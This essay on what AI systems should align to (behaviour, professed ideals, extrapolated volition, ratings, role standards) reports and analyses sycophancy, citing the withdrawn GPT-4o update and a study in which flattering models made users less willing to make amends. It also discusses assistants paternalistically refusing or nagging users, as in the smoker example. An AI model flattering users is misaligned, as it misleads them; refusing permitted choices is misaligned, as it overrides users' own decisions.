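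Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's feed. But Milli's participants rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher than the most recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations) and rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). They also saw more anger in the algorithm's tweets (by 0.47) and more hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24).

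The researchers then made a third feed from the tweets each person had said they wanted. It contained less anger than the algorithm's feed. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Following people's stated preferences therefore made the feed more pleasant but not fairer. The result might be different on a real platform, since the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and few of those may have been civil tweets from the other side.

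Different kinds of engagement can also suggest different values. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with the values expressed in posts. Users' stated values correlated at .30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −.15 with the values in posts the algorithm promoted. When the researchers repeated the study, the correlation for promoted posts was still negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

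The posts people liked or reposted matched their stated values fairly well (correlations between .22 and .41), but the posts they replied to did not (−.07 for Democrats and .06 for Republicans). Perhaps people reply to posts that annoy them. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, which may explain why its algorithm promotes posts that conflict with users' values. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation directly, and their engagement data came from only 149 people.

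A company that decides to follow conduct still has to choose which conduct to follow. People usually favor conduct as evidence because it requires sacrifice and is hard to fake, but a click or an angry reply takes almost no effort. The evidence from social media feeds is a good reason to distrust such behavior as a guide to what people want, but a much weaker reason to distrust choices like taking a pay cut.

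### The case for ideals

People often endorse better standards than they live by. A manager may believe in fair hiring and still favor applicants who remind him of himself. An AI system trained on his past decisions would learn his favoritism, while one trained on his principles might help him stop. Ideals can also improve before habits do, since people can decide that a practice is wrong while still doing it.

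Professed ideals can be bad too. In Huckleberry Finn's town, a system that followed what people professed would have sent Jim back to slavery. Gabriel argues more generally that neither what people do nor what they believe can settle what an AI ought to do, because people could be mistaken about both.

Anthropic is one of two leading developers that now write down the ideals they want their models to follow, in a document it calls a constitution. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company says that it explains the reasons for its guidance. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the document in training to create example data and rank answers. The constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

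OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026. It wants its models to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care. The Model Spec also has a new section on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what a person intends and prefers, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Conduct can be part of that evidence, within the limits set by the written principles.

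These documents are themselves professed values, and the companies admit that their models don't always follow them. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* says that Claude's behavior might not always reflect its ideals. OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Lists of ideals often have this weakness. Almost everyone endorses both honesty and kindness, but a model also needs to know when kindness justifies a small lie.

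### Hypocrisy, paternalism and impossible demands

An AI that took people's ideals literally could demand far more of them than they expect of themselves. Most of the professors in Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey praised giving away a tenth of one's income, but even the donors gave far less on average. Most of them would be astonished if a budgeting assistant treated their praise as an order and sent a tenth of each salary to charity.

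People may also profess a standard because it makes them look good, or because they want it to apply to others. Survey respondents wanted other people to buy self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but if a carmaker built only those cars, probably few of the respondents would buy one.

An assistant that always sides with its user's ideals can also become a nuisance or a bully. A man who once said he wanted to eat better may not want the assistant to argue with him every time he orders a pizza. He may have meant only that he wanted to eat better in general, in which case the assistant would be enforcing a stricter rule than he adopted.

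It is also hard to decide whose ideals a widely used model should follow. A company that writes the principles itself chooses for millions of people who had no part in the decision. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, then trained a model on the results. This gives more people a say, but a vote on a one-line rule is closer to a survey answer than to a considered moral judgment, and Americans are a small share of chatbot users.

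*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) notes that when organizers simply gather comments from the public, it is unclear whether to look for people's values, goals, preferences or favored policies. The paper defines values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are only a means to something else. Researchers can then ask people about choices they made according to their values. A nurse might describe staying late with a frightened patient and explain what she was paying attention to. Her account would connect a professed value to something she did, though she might still choose a flattering example.

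### Extrapolating what people would want

In his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious way to get beyond people's present ideals. Roughly, a very powerful AI would predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act only where those predicted wishes agreed.

In a simple case from the essay, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B serves his wish better than obeying him. Fred would agree as soon as he opened the box, so the prediction that he would prefer box B is easy to check. It is much harder to predict what a whole society would want after decades of learning and argument.

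The proposal allows for moral progress, since slaveholders who knew more about the people they enslaved might come to reject slavery. But it has the same problem as ideal-adviser theories: people may end up wanting different things depending on how they learn the facts. People today would also struggle to check the AI's answer. If the answer was that a wiser humanity would want something nearly everyone now finds repugnant, they couldn't easily tell whether the AI had discovered a moral truth or made a mistake.

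### Quick approval

The ratings that developers use in post-training are neither conduct nor considered ideals. A careful rater may check the facts before rating a response, but a user who presses a thumbs-up button may just be pleased with it.

OpenAI ran into this difference in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users noticed that the new version praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but small-scale tests suggested that users liked it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

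Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives. Participants who got sycophantic answers became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more.

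Suppose one of these participants had just quarreled with his sister. If asked beforehand, he would probably have said that he wanted honest advice and hoped to make up with her. A model trained on his ratings would learn not to give him honest advice or help him make up with her. His ratings would be a poor guide to his ideals and would also reveal little about his conduct, since pressing a button doesn't commit him to anything.

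### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers shouldn't treat preferences as the target at all, whether inferred from choices or from ratings. People construct their preferences from reasons and values as they go, so these preferences change over time and conflict between contexts. When that happens, it is unclear what it would mean for an AI to match them.

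Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to how developers use ratings. A rater who marks one answer as less harmful than another has applied one standard but hasn't said which answer she prefers overall. Adding up thousands of such ratings as if they were preferences hides this difference and the disagreements between raters.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate and agree on those standards. People already expect a pharmacist to answer questions honestly, keep records private and refuse to sell some drugs without a prescription, whatever a particular customer prefers. A tutoring system and a shopping assistant could have different standards, so society wouldn't have to agree on a single set of values for all AI.

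Under the proposal, negotiators would still have to decide whether to adopt the standards people praise or those they are willing to live under. Powerful companies might get more of what they want than users do, and an agreement that satisfies all the negotiators can still harm people who weren't included. Many AI roles are also too new to have settled duties like those pharmacists have worked out over centuries, and a general-purpose assistant might act as a secretary, a tutor and a confidant within an hour.

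Someone who thinks AI should follow preferences might add that role standards matter only because people prefer living under them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that people often accept a standard as fair while preferring an exception for themselves. The surveys about self-driving cars suggest that this is common.

### Helping someone break a resolution

On Monday, the smoker tells her AI assistant that she has resolved to quit and asks it to help her stick to it. On Friday evening, after a bad day at work, she tells it to order a packet of cigarettes. The table shows what the assistant would probably do under each approach.

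| The assistant follows | What it probably does on Friday |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | Orders the packet, unless Monday's request still counts |
| Her expressed intentions | Unclear, since Monday's resolution and Friday's order are both intentions |
| Her revealed preferences | Orders the packet, and might have done so before she asked |
| Her informed preferences | Depends on how it thinks full information would change her mind |
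| Her interests | Refuses, or offers nicotine patches |
| Her professed ideals | Holds her to Monday's resolution |
| Moral principles | Leaves it to her, unless the smoke would harm someone else |
| Quick approval | Orders the packet and tells her she has earned it |
| Standards for its role | Depends on the role, but probably reminds her of Monday and asks if she is sure |

Several of these answers depend on facts the assistant may not have. If the smoker has decided to postpone quitting until a stressful project is over, she has revised her resolution for a reason and isn't being weak in Holton's sense. But the same order could also be the lapse she worried about on Monday. Her purchase history favors the cigarettes, but if she has also deposited money that she will lose if she smokes, some of her conduct favors the resolution.

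Role standards handle part of the problem well. People expect a shop assistant to sell cigarettes to an adult without comment, but they expect objections from a coach whom a smoker has hired to help her quit. By asking her AI assistant for help on Monday, the smoker gave it part of the coach's role. She didn't say how far it should go, and no settled custom determines that.

The assistant could have asked her on Monday whether she wanted a reminder, an hour's delay or a refusal until the next morning. Her answer would be a statement about what she wants, but also a decision with consequences, because she knows she will dislike the delay when it comes. If she chose the delay and the assistant then waited an hour before ordering, it would be following her plan rather than imposing its own view of her health.

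A delay is safer than a refusal. At the gym, many people accepted restrictions they had no use for, and the smoker might have a good reason on Friday that she didn't foresee. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, a sensible host doesn't refill the chips automatically but doesn't ban them from the party. The researchers acknowledge that a ban could be best for something as addictive as cigarettes.

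The assistant couldn't enforce a ban anyway, because the smoker can walk to the shop or open a more permissive app. If developers compete for users' approval on Friday evening, the permissive app will probably get better ratings, including from people who will wish the next morning that it had made them wait.
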